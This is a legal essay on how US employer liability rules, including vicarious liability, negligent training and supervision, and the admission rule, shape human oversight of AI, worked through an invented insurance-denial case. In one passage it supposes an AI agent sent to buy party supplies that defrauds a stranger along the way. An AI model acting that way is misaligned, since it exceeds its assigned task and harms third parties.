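# How employer liability rules affect the quality of human oversight of AI

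## What is human oversight of AI, and who can be made to pay when it fails?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and can step in when the output is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that someone has the job of watching the system and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. If that person misses an error and someone is harmed, liability law decides who pays, which may be the overseer's employer, the overseer, or the firm that built the system. The employer usually also sets overseers' workload, training and targets, so liability rules could affect how well they check the system's output.

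An invented insurance claim shows the parts of human oversight. A patient recovering from a stroke has a health policy bought directly from an insurer, and the patient's doctor requests three more weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. The insurer runs the request through an AI system supplied by an outside software firm. The system wrongly predicts that the patient can manage at home, giving no weight to a nurse's note in the file that records two falls that week, and recommends denying the claim. A reviewer on the insurer's staff, who has clinical training and formal power to overrule the system, approves the denial after six seconds. The patient goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks a hip.

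In this example, the reviewer is the operator, the person who uses or checks an AI system's output at work and can accept, correct or reject it. The insurer is the operator's employer and decides how to use the system. The software firm is the developer.

Plaintiffs have sued American insurers over similar facts. *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes several such suits. In one, members of a private plan allege that an algorithm let the insurer's doctors deny claims in batches without meaningful review. In at least two others, members of Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that deliver the federal benefits for older people) allege that their insurers used an unreliable AI model in place of doctors to decide on care after a hospital stay. No court has yet ruled on the merits. Much of the argument so far concerns whether federal law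 displaces the state-law claims. The stroke patient's policy is neither a Medicare plan nor a benefit from a private employer, so that dispute can be set aside here.

### What an operator needs

A person monitoring an AI system may still have no real chance of catching its errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an operator must meet for oversight to reduce risk. The operator needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose that action), self-control (the ability to decide on the action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the harm). In an ordinary workplace, this means the operator needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to make the effort.

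Epistemic access comes from information and competence together, and neither is much use without the other. The insurer's reviewer needs to see the nurse's note as well as the system's recommendation, and to know what two falls in a week mean for a stroke patient.

Lack of time is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues treat sustained attention as part of self-control, and give the example of a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Six seconds is a more basic problem, because nobody can read a hospital file that fast, however alert they are.

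Authority means that overruling the system has an effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the operator's decisions by default. Formal authority can also disappear in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

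Finally, overseers need a reason to review carefully. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and could have stopped the wrong ones, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many went out without proper review. An insurer that grades reviewers on files closed per hour gives them much the same incentive.

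### Automation bias

Even an operator with time and authority may go along with a machine that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook problems the machine fails to detect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using software that advises them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

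That definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the system wrongly recommends denial and the reviewer denies. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the insurer's system also flags files that contain danger signs, but has not flagged this one. A reviewer who therefore never looks for a record of falls has made an omission error.

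The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias has several interacting causes. Some lie in the design of the system, which the developer controls. Others lie in the operator's motivation or in the organisation around the operator, where the employer has more say. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that it is hard to prove the bias was at work in a particular case. The reviewer who approved a file in six seconds may have trusted the system too much, or may have distrusted it but had four hundred files to clear by evening. An observer could not tell which, and a course on automation bias could help only with the first problem.

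### Real and documented oversight

Real oversight is checking that catches and corrects a substantial share of the AI system's errors. Documented oversight is the set of policies, training certificates, sign-offs and logs showing that the employer required checking or that someone recorded it, whether or not the checking catches anything.

Other writers make nearly the same distinction. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions, rather than serving as a procedural formality. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of deployed AI and observe that human review can exist in name only when the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority.

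A firm can have either kind without the other. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system, and 100 of every 1,000 denials it recommends are wrong.

The first insurer has a written oversight policy. Every reviewer has a certificate from a course on automation bias, and every denial is recorded with a name, a time stamp and a ticked box confirming individual review. Reviewers get a few seconds per file and catch 3 of the 100 errors, so there is almost no real oversight despite the documentation.

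The second insurer is small and disorganised. It has no written policy or training course, and it records only whether it paid each claim. But its reviewers are experienced nurses who spend 15 minutes on each file and call the treating doctor when something looks odd. They catch 70 of the 100. This is real oversight, but the insurer would struggle to prove it to an outsider.

These figures are made up, and counting only the errors caught is a simplification. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 errors but also overturn 900 correct recommendations. Gaube and colleagues therefore rank error detection alone below a more demanding standard, "synergy", in which operators intervene when outputs are wrong, leave sound ones unchanged, and perform better with the system than either the operators or the system would separately.

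Measuring results also requires records, because a firm has to track what its reviewers miss. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers both. Some of its items are paperwork, such as a documented governance framework, mandatory training when staff join, and decision logs. The first insurer could honestly tick most of these and still send the stroke patient home. Other items bear directly on whether checking works, such as a maximum workload per shift, authority to halt the system without reprisal, and planted errors with a record of how many the operators spot.

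### Torts, negligence and strict liability

The stroke patient's claim for the broken hip falls under tort law. A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property, and for which the victim can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so the details vary by state.

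The most common tort is negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff ordinarily has to prove four elements.

The first requirement is that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Drivers owe this duty to other people on the road, and doctors owe it to their patients. A California appeal court held in *Mintz v. Blue Cross* (2009) that the administrator of a health plan also owes its members a duty of care to protect them from physical injury caused by negligent benefit decisions. This duty is less obvious than a driver's or a doctor's because the relationship between administrator and member looks like a matter of contract.

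Breach means the defendant fell short of that level of care. A well-known test is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies it to AI. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose reading the stroke patient's file properly would take ten minutes and cost $15, and skipping it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected loss is $200, which is more than $15, so failing to read the file properly is a breach.

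The calculation is easy here because anyone who opened the nurse's note could see the error. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, explains why many AI errors are different. Breach makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm, and people often buy AI systems to find patterns that humans cannot see. If the prediction had rested on a subtle statistical pattern across thousands of patients, and the file had shown nothing wrong, a careful reviewer might also have approved the denial. Htin uses the formula to describe the same problem. When the operator cannot see what the system detects, B approaches infinity and the test gives no useful answer.

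Causation has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough, which usually means the defendant could have anticipated that kind of harm. A fall at home is easy to anticipate when the patient's file records two falls that week. The first part could be harder to prove, because the insurer might argue that the patient would have fallen in the hospital as well.

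Finally, the harm must be of a kind the law recognises. A broken hip qualifies. If the patient had instead stayed in hospital and paid the bill, the loss would be purely financial, and courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for that.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even without having been careless. The main example is products liability, under which the commercial seller of a defective product pays for injuries that the defect causes. Selbst notes that the word "strict" fits manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint. It fits design defects less well, because many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which involves weighing costs and benefits much as in negligence.

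### Four routes to compensation

The patient can seek compensation for the hip in four ways and can try several at once, but cannot legally collect twice for the same loss.

- The employer may be liable vicariously, that is, for another person's wrong. Under the rule of respondeat superior, the patient must prove that the reviewer committed a tort, here negligence, within the scope of employment.
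- The employer may be liable for its own negligence. The patient must prove that the insurer itself failed to take reasonable care, for example in training, staffing or supervision, and that this failure caused the injury.
- The reviewer may be personally liable. The patient must prove all four elements of negligence against the reviewer as an individual.
- The developer may be liable for a defective product. The patient must prove that the developer sold the system commercially, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury.

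Vicarious liability is strict in that the insurer can be liable however careful it was, but it still requires fault by someone on its staff. If no reasonable reviewer could have found the error, the vicarious claim fails along with the claim against the reviewer. A claim for the insurer's own negligence can still succeed, because the insurer may have been careless in giving the reviewer six seconds per file and no means of spotting the mistake.

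Some states have written employer liability into their statutes for health insurers. Section 88.002 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code includes both routes to employer liability. An insurer is liable for harm caused by its own failure to use ordinary care when making treatment decisions, and for harm caused by the treatment decisions of its employees and agents. In 2005 the Texas Legislature excluded benefit plans regulated under ERISA, the federal law on benefits from private employers, which is another reason the stroke patient in our example has a policy bought directly. California's Civil Code, in the version FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, requires health plans to use ordinary care in arranging medically necessary services that the plan covers, and makes them liable, under certain conditions, when a breach leads to denial or delay of those services.

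A products liability claim against the developer requires that the AI system count as a "product". The Congressional Research Service reports that many courts have limited products liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and have treated software as a service or as the expression of ideas. Some recent decisions have treated software as a product where a developer mass-markets software of its own design and the harm comes from features it controls. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court let product claims proceed over alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot expressed. The insurer's system might or might not count as a product. A standard package sold to dozens of insurers looks more like one than a model custom-built for a single insurer.

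## When must an employer pay for a worker who trusted an AI system?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the usual American statement of respondeat superior. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its restatements summarise judge-made law. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Under this restatement, the stroke patient has to show that the reviewer was an employee, that the reviewer committed a tort, and that approving the denial was within the scope of the reviewer's job.

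An employer cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful itself. Economists defend this strict rule partly because it gives employers a reason to prevent errors by whatever means work best.

When a reviewer's mistake was to trust an AI system, employment and scope will usually be easy to show. The tort is harder.

### Employees, contractors and injured colleagues

Under this rule, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A worker need not be paid, so an unpaid intern can be an employee. An independent contractor, who agrees to deliver a result and decides how to produce it, is not an employee, so a firm that hires one does not ordinarily pay for the contractor's torts.

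The insurer could try to avoid this liability by hiring an outside company to do the reviews. But courts look at how much control the insurer has over the reviewers, and the contract's description of them is not decisive. If the insurer makes the reviewers use its software, fixes the number of files per hour and limits the reasons for overruling the system, the patient can argue that they are in effect its employees. An insurer that lets them work as they see fit is less exposed to that argument, but gives up its power to make them check properly. Outsourcing would help less in Texas, because the state's statute on health insurers covers treatment decisions by an insurer's agents as well as its employees.

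In the United States, employees injured on the job can rarely use respondeat superior to recover from their own employer. Workers' compensation covers their injuries without proof of fault, and in exchange it usually bars them from suing the employer in tort. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to judge whether a robot's path is clear, and an employee carelessly accepts a wrong "clear" signal. If the robot hits a customer and a colleague, the customer can sue the warehouse for the employee's negligence, but the colleague would ordinarily get medical costs and part of their lost wages, with no damages for pain. The colleague could still sue an outside firm, such as the AI system's developer. Exceptions to the bar vary by state but commonly include harm that the employer intended.

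### Breaking the employer's AI policy

Suppose the insurer has a written rule that reviewers must read the whole file before approving a denial, and the reviewer approved this one without opening the file. The insurer might argue that it never authorised reviewers to approve denials that way, so the approval fell outside the scope of the job.

An employer has a weak argument that a reviewer acted outside the scope of employment by approving denials in a way the employer had forbidden. Under the Restatement, employees act within that scope when they do work the employer assigned or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside it only if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Approving denials is the reviewer's assigned work, even when the reviewer does it in a forbidden way.

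Other versions of the test lead to much the same result. The previous Restatement, from 1958, had more conditions. According to vLex's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008), the conduct had to be of the kind the job involved, happen substantially within the authorised time and place, and be meant at least partly to serve the employer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025) gives juries a broader test, which covers conduct that is reasonably related to the kinds of tasks the employee does or reasonably foreseeable in light of the employer's business or the employee's responsibilities.

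Liability is less clear when a reviewer uses a banned tool. Suppose the insurer forbids staff to use public chatbots, and a reviewer with a long queue pastes the patient's file into one, asks whether the denial is sound and approves the denial when the answer is yes. All three tests probably still cover this, because the reviewer was working through the insurer's files, in working hours, to meet the insurer's targets. The Restatement would not cover a reviewer who looked up a former partner's medical record and posted it online out of spite, because doing so served no purpose of the insurer's.

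An employer can't end its liability just by prohibiting the conduct. If it could, a handbook rule against carelessness would free it from paying for any worker's carelessness. The insurer's rule about reading the whole file might even help the patient, as evidence of what the insurer thought a careful review required.

### No employee wrong, no employer liability

The vicarious claim depends on the reviewer's negligence. If a reasonable reviewer would also have approved the denial, the claim fails, even though the AI system was wrong, the patient was badly hurt and the insurer saved money by using the system.

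A reviewer might miss an error without negligence because nobody could have detected it, or because the employer allowed too little time.

Selbst's discussion of undetectable errors separates AI systems that replicate human abilities from those meant to exceed them. People can check a vision system that labels buses and crosswalks because they know what those look like. A security system that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a computer network is harder to check. If intruders were already inside the network while the system was learning, it will treat their traffic as normal, and an IT professional has no independent standard of "normal" to check it against. Treatment recommendations tailored to one patient are also hard to check, because even after a bad outcome it may be impossible to know whether a different treatment would have gone better.

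Selbst expects that injured people will regularly lose negligence claims as a result, because these errors make up a predictable percentage of the system's output and are no longer the user's fault. Vicarious claims against employers would fail too.

One reply is that a harm can be foreseeable in general even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article first published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues this way against developers who call a harm unforeseeable because the AI system caused it in a novel or obscure way. The argument works better against a firm than against a reviewer. If 100 of every 1,000 recommended denials are wrong, the insurer can foresee roughly how many patients it will wrongly turn down and can decide whether to use the system. But a reviewer deciding a single file cannot tell from the error rate whether that file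 is one of the 100.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) uses economic reasoning to reach a compatible position. It argues that a doctor who uses a tool while fully aware of its error rate should share responsibility with the developer, but that users' accountability should grow with their capacity to make informed decisions about deployment. The insurer's reviewer makes no decisions about deployment.

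### Six seconds or ten minutes

In the stroke patient's case the error was easy to detect, since the nurse's note was in the file. The only obstacle was time.

Suppose the insurer allows ten minutes per file. The reviewer takes all ten but skims past the note about two falls that week, because the system's recommendation looked confident. A reasonable reviewer would have read the note in that time, so this reviewer was negligent. If that negligence caused the injury, the insurer pays, even if it trained the reviewer well. The negligence is even clearer if the reviewer clicked "approve" after six seconds to go home early.

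Now suppose the insurer's quota leaves six seconds per file, so spending ten minutes on this patient would mean leaving a hundred other files unopened. The Hand formula then gives different results for the insurer and the reviewer. The insurer's burden for a proper reading is $15, against an expected loss of $200, while the reviewer's burden is missing the quota by a hundred files and perhaps losing the job. On this view, the reviewer acted as any reasonable person in the same position would have, and the vicarious claim fails.

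The insurer is liable if the reviewer rushed an approval out of laziness, but may not be if the insurer set the pace, even when both approvals took the same time. The less time an employer allows for checking, the harder it is to say that the employee checked carelessly, so the patient would then have to sue the insurer for its own negligence in setting the quota.

The patient could answer that a clinician who certifies that they individually reviewed a file, knowing that they did not, could have refused to sign. The standard of care for licensed professionals comes largely from their profession, and an employer's quota does not obviously lower it. English law may also support the patient's argument. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported legal group chaired by a senior judge, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's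 *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent for failing to validate an AI system's output.

Showing that every other reviewer works just as fast is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand found two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though tug owners did not generally supply them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

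The insurer might dispute causation by arguing that, had this reviewer refused to sign, it would have passed the file to a colleague with the same quota, who would have approved the denial anyway. A court may not be receptive to this defense, since it implies that all the insurer's reviews were equally bad. No court has yet reached the merits in the American insurance suits described earlier, so it is hard to say how much a quota would excuse.

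Causation also depends on how often careful review catches the relevant kind of error. If careful reviewers catch 70 of every 100 such errors, the patient can show that careful review would more likely than not have caught this one, which meets the ordinary standard of proof. If they catch only 40, the patient loses under that standard, even though the carelessness took away a 40% chance of avoiding the injury. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the full loss by the probability that the negligence caused it. For a $200,000 loss and a 40% chance, the patient would get $80,000.

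Some proposals to protect operators would make it even harder to hold employers liable. In *Whodunit?*, a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson argues for a "negligence shield" that would make end users of AI liable only for intentional or reckless misuse. Pearson worries that people cannot be expected to understand such complex and fast-changing technology, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage them from using it. But if the shield means that a careless reviewer commits no tort, it also protects the employer from vicarious liability. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the reviewer personally immune from suit while still treating the carelessness as a tort.

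### Could the AI system be the wrongdoer?

If the reviewer did nothing wrong, the patient might try to attribute the AI system's error to the insurer, as if the system were an employee. How much time the reviewer had would then no longer matter.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes treating AI systems as agents and holding the people or companies behind them strictly liable under respondeat superior. Lior prefers this to other analogies, such as products, animals or electronic persons. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that the company behind an AI system should be liable because it can bear or insure the cost of an injury, while the system has no money to pay anyone. Lior adds that liability gives the company a reason to choose, train and monitor the system carefully.

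The principal, the party that answers for the agent, would be whoever is best able to influence the system through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Lior expects that this will often be the developer early in a system's life and, as use spreads, increasingly the firm that owns or uses it. Where several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole loss. The stroke patient could then recover damages from the insurer, and perhaps from the software firm, without showing that the reviewer was careless.

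The obvious objection is that software cannot commit a tort, because a tort is a breach of a legal duty and only a person or an organisation with legal personality can owe one. Another problem is that the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) observes that under existing law, if nobody designed or used a machine carelessly, harm from its unpredictable behaviour resembles harm from a natural event, because there is no wrongdoer.

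The English law firm Slaughter and May reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because a tool is not a person, though an employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee's use of one. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, warn that a liability gap will open as AI systems replace employees. Victims can sue the employer when an employee does a job badly, but there may be no tort to attribute to the employer if software does the job equally badly. They think victims should not lose rights merely because a firm changed its technology, and they discuss a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI.

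Huberman would instead create a new legal category for machines, "pure legal agents", which could act for someone else but would have no rights or duties of their own. Whoever deployed a machine would pay for harm it caused in the course of its deployment if its behaviour met the definition of a tort. Huberman has physical machines in mind, such as cars and surgical robots, so the theory would need some extension to cover a system that only recommends denying claims.

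Courts can sometimes hold the company liable without any of this. Lior mentions that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity to avoid honoring a discount the chatbot had promised a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

### What would count as negligence by software?

Even if a legislature accepted an AI system as an agent, someone would still have to decide when it had been negligent. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing.

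Suppose human reviewers working alone cause 5 injuries per 1,000 denials, and the AI system that insurers use causes 10. If humans handle 60% of denials and the system 40%, the combined rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 per 1,000. The system's rate is higher than that, so it counts as negligent. But if insurers then use the same system for every denial, the combined rate rises to 10, and the system meets the standard without having improved. Diamantis expects the test to grow more demanding over time. That is right if algorithms get better as they spread, but in this example the test becomes less demanding because a system worse than the human reviewers replaces them.

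Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of statistical baselines. If most competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing the model with those doctors largely means comparing it with itself. General-purpose systems may also have no sensible comparison group. Ramakrishnan's example is an AI assistant that runs a whole house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human does that job, and it is unclear which other AI systems should count as doing it.

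Ramakrishnan also disagrees with Lior about scope of employment. Lior thinks this limit on liability disappears for AI, because software exists only to carry out its makers' tasks and has no private business to pursue. Ramakrishnan imagines a user sending an AI agent online to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauding a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Holding the user or developer vicariously liable for that fraud would stretch the ordinary rule. Ramakrishnan's view seems more persuasive, at least for agents that choose their own intermediate steps. An insurer's system that only recommends approving or denying claims has little opportunity to act outside its assigned task.

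Ramakrishnan sees one clear advantage in vicarious liability for AI. Negligence law offers little protection against purely financial loss, so a person who loses money to an AI agent's "fraud" may have no negligence claim against a careless developer. The victim could recover if the developer were liable for the agent's "fraud" as an employer is for an employee's. Ramakrishnan would still rather fill such gaps by extending developers' own duty of care.

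The reason is that a company can be careless even when its AI system performs as well as anyone could expect. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model's answer to a user describes a poisonous mushroom as edible because the developer connected the model to an unreliable database. Ramakrishnan argues that it would be absurd to excuse the developer on the ground that the model's reliance on the database was reasonable.

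The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose it never loaded nurses' notes into its records, so neither the AI system nor the reviewer could have known about the two falls. The recommendation was sensible on the information available, and so was the approval, even after ten minutes of careful reading. Neither the system nor the reviewer did anything that would count as negligence, so there is still no negligence to attribute to the insurer, although it caused the problem by leaving the notes out.

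## When is the employer itself at fault for poor training or supervision?

An insurer that leaves nurses' notes out of its records has made its own mistake, and the stroke patient can sue the insurer for it without blaming the reviewer. Lawyers call this a direct negligence claim. *It's Not My Fault* (Percy, 2026) lists the usual forms, which include carelessly hiring, training or supervising workers, keeping an unfit worker, and failing to set safe procedures or maintain equipment. Percy regards them all as ordinary negligence, because a business whose work creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury has a duty to run that work with reasonable care.

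This claim focuses more closely than the patient's other possible claims on how the insurer organised its checking. But in some states the insurer can get the claim dismissed before trial, and in others it fails unless the reviewer was careless too.

### What the patient has to prove

In a negligent training claim, the patient has to identify something a reasonable insurer would have taught its reviewers and show that this insurer's failure to teach it led to the injury. Suppose the insurer's course explained how to accept or reject a recommendation but never mentioned that the AI system gives little weight to nurses' notes. That omission is directly relevant to the broken hip, unlike a failure to teach reviewers about data privacy, however serious.

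Htin would require employers to train operators for an AI system's failures as well as its normal use. A hospital with a diagnostic AI system would have to run simulations in which the system gives made-up or biased results, much as federal rail regulations require training on the limits of automated train control. Htin thinks a hospital that skips this training should be liable. A court would probably still want evidence that the training helps people catch more errors.

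Negligent supervision usually depends on what the employer knew or should have known. Suppose the insurer's logs show that a reviewer approves 400 denials a day and overrules the system once a month, while half the patients who appeal those denials win. The insurer should know from these logs that it has a problem, so failing to read them is a poor defence. The patient must also show that proper supervision would have prevented the injury.

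Some courts also require proof that the employee did something wrong. According to FindLaw's text of *Baldwin v. Central Iowa Hospital Corp* (2026), a plaintiff in Iowa who alleges negligent hiring, retention or supervision must prove both that the employer was negligent and the employee committed a tort. So if the reviewer committed no tort because of the six-second quota, the supervision claim fails along with the vicarious liability claim.

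The patient could instead argue that the insurer's own orders were careless. Percy notes that the 1958 Restatement of Agency recognised liability for giving negligent orders and for failing to make proper regulations, and argues that an employer's negligence does not always depend on an employee's. A trucking company that neglects its trucks' brakes is at fault even if the driver drove carefully. Leaving the nurses' notes out of the file resembles neglecting the brakes. The six-second quota is harder to classify, because a court could see it as a dangerous way to run a business or as simply poor supervision.

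A firm might also be negligent in choosing or monitoring the AI system. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies negligent hiring and negligent supervision to companies that delegate work to AI agents. This is a problem in a state with Iowa's rule, because software cannot commit a tort. It would be simpler to allege that the insurer was careless in choosing and using a tool.

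### Does the insurer need a second reader?

An employer can use the Hand formula to work out how much checking to pay for, if it has the numbers. Suppose the insurer could hire a second reader for $60,000 a year to recheck the denials that its reviewers approve. The second reader would catch 8 errors a year that the first reviewers missed, each causing $10,000 of harm on average. Hiring the reader would therefore avoid 8 × $10,000 = $80,000 of harm a year, which is more than the $60,000 cost, so the insurer is negligent if it doesn't.

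The formula applies to each extra precaution separately. A third reader at the same $60,000 salary who would catch only 3 more errors would prevent $30,000 of harm, so the insurer need not hire one. The second reader also needs enough time to read each file. With six seconds per file, that reader might catch 2 errors and prevent $20,000 of harm. An insurer that pays $60,000 for this has still not taken the precaution the formula requires, which is a reader who can catch 8 errors.

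Even so, the insurer might not have to pay anyone. Suppose 20 errors a year get past the first reviewers. A second reader would have caught 8 of them, so each of the 20 victims can show only a 40% chance that a second reader would have prevented the injury. If they have no better evidence, all 20 lose under the ordinary standard of proof, although the insurer was negligent toward all of them. Under the loss-of-chance rule, each would get 40% of $10,000, or $4,000. The total is $80,000, which equals the harm that a second reader would have prevented.

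The stroke patient has better evidence than that, because any careful reader would probably have noticed the nurse's note.

Htin hopes this kind of calculation will make breaches "mathematically evident" when an employer skips cheap safety measures. The calculation is easy here only because the example supplies the figure of 8 caught errors. A real insurer would have to recheck a sample of its denials to get that figure, and a patient's lawyers would have to obtain it from the insurer.

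### The admission rule

In some states, an employer can get direct claims about training and supervision dismissed by admitting that it is vicariously liable, without admitting that its employee was careless. The insurer would concede only that the reviewer was doing the insurer's work and that it must therefore pay if the jury finds the reviewer negligent. The dismissal often comes before the patient's lawyers have obtained any documents about training. Lawyers call this the admission rule, the preemption rule or, after the 1995 Missouri case *McHaffie v. Bunch*, the McHaffie rule.

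Percy traces the rule further back, to the Maryland case of *Houlihan v. McCall* (1951). The jury had heard about a truck driver's earlier convictions for reckless driving. The employer had already accepted that the driver was on the job, and the appeal court thought the convictions could only inflame the jury. In 1954 California's highest court reasoned similarly about a dump-truck driver with 37 traffic violations. These decisions concerned what evidence a jury should hear, and Percy objects that later courts used them to throw out the whole claim at the start.

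*Baldwin* applied the rule to a hospital. Garrett Baldwin's widow argued that the hospital should not have kept a critical-care nurse on after an earlier incident in which another patient died. By her account, the nurse did not check that Baldwin's dialysis tubing was secure and fastened it to the bed rail with too little slack. When the nurse repositioned him, the catheter came out of his neck and his heart stopped. He died 12 days later, from causes that the two sides dispute. The hospital agreed to answer for any negligence by its nurses, and in May 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously barred the retention claim. HCAMag's *Iowa Supreme Court bars negligent retention claims when vicarious liability is conceded* (2026) describes the ruling as a powerful way for employers to keep HR files and past discipline out of trials.

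Courts that favour the rule reason that the direct claim adds nothing, because the plaintiff has to prove the employee's negligence either way and the employer has already agreed to pay for it. The Colorado Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *In Re Ferrer* (2017), and also on the risk that a jury would award the same damages twice.

The weakness in this argument is that the employer has agreed to pay only for the employee's share of the fault. Suppose a patient loses $200,000 in a state where defendants pay only for their own shares, and a jury would assign 20% of the fault to the reviewer, 40% to the insurer for its training and workload, and 40% to the developer. The insurer would owe both its own share and the reviewer's, or $120,000. Under the admission rule, the jury cannot assign any fault to the insurer's own conduct. If it still thinks the developer is twice as much to blame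 as the reviewer, the insurer owes only the reviewer's one third, about $67,000, and the developer pays the rest. The Tennessee Supreme Court rejected the rule as incompatible with the state's system of dividing damages by fault (Page, 2024).

Supporters of the rule can point to a case in which fault moved the other way. *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* (2025) concerned a collision in Texas between a pickup and a Werner truck. Young recounts in a concurring opinion that the jury first divided fault between the two drivers and put 45% on Werner's driver. When the jury also considered how other Werner employees had handled hiring, training and supervision, Werner's total share rose to 84%. Young thinks this shows the confusion that the admission rule prevents. But the jury may have thought that the company was more to blame than its driver, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which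 reading is right.

The rule does more damage when the employee did nothing wrong. The insurer could admit that the reviewer was acting within the scope of the job, get the training and supervision claims dismissed, and then argue that the reviewer was as careful as six seconds allowed. If the jury agreed, the patient would get nothing. *Win for Employers* (Cagan, 2025) reports a similar Florida appeal decision. The jury found the employee not negligent, so the employer was not vicariously liable, and the court held that claims for negligent training and supervision apply only when an employee acts outside the scope of employment. Individual supervisors may still face such claims in Florida, although their employer does not.

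Employers also use the rule to avoid handing over evidence. In *Avoiding a Direct Hit*, the law firm Goldberg Segalla advises trucking companies to consider admitting that the driver was on the job, partly because this gives them grounds to resist requests for hiring and training documents. An insurer could do the same to withhold its reviewers' training materials or quotas, though the quota would still be relevant if the insurer relied on it to defend the reviewer.

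The admission rule still leaves employers some reason to train people well, because they pay for their employees' carelessness whether or not a jury hears about the training. This incentive is weakest when the fault lies in a workload that may excuse the employee.

### Where the rule applies

State courts are divided over the rule. Percy reports that the highest courts of seven states have rejected it since 2008, most recently Tennessee's in 2024. Iowa's highest court then adopted it. The table combines Percy's survey with the one in the Iowa opinion.

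| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Highest court follows the rule | California, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Missouri, Wyoming |
| Lower appeal courts follow it | Florida, Mississippi, New York, Washington, several Texas courts |
| Highest court rejects it | Georgia, Illinois, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah |
| Legislature overturned it | Colorado |

The Colorado Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Ferrer*, and the legislature reversed it in 2021. The same year, the court let a negligent hiring claim against a birth centre go ahead in *In Re Brown v. Long Romero* because the plaintiffs had not asserted vicarious liability. A plaintiff who leaves out vicarious liability keeps the evidence about the employer in the case but gives up the simpler claim.

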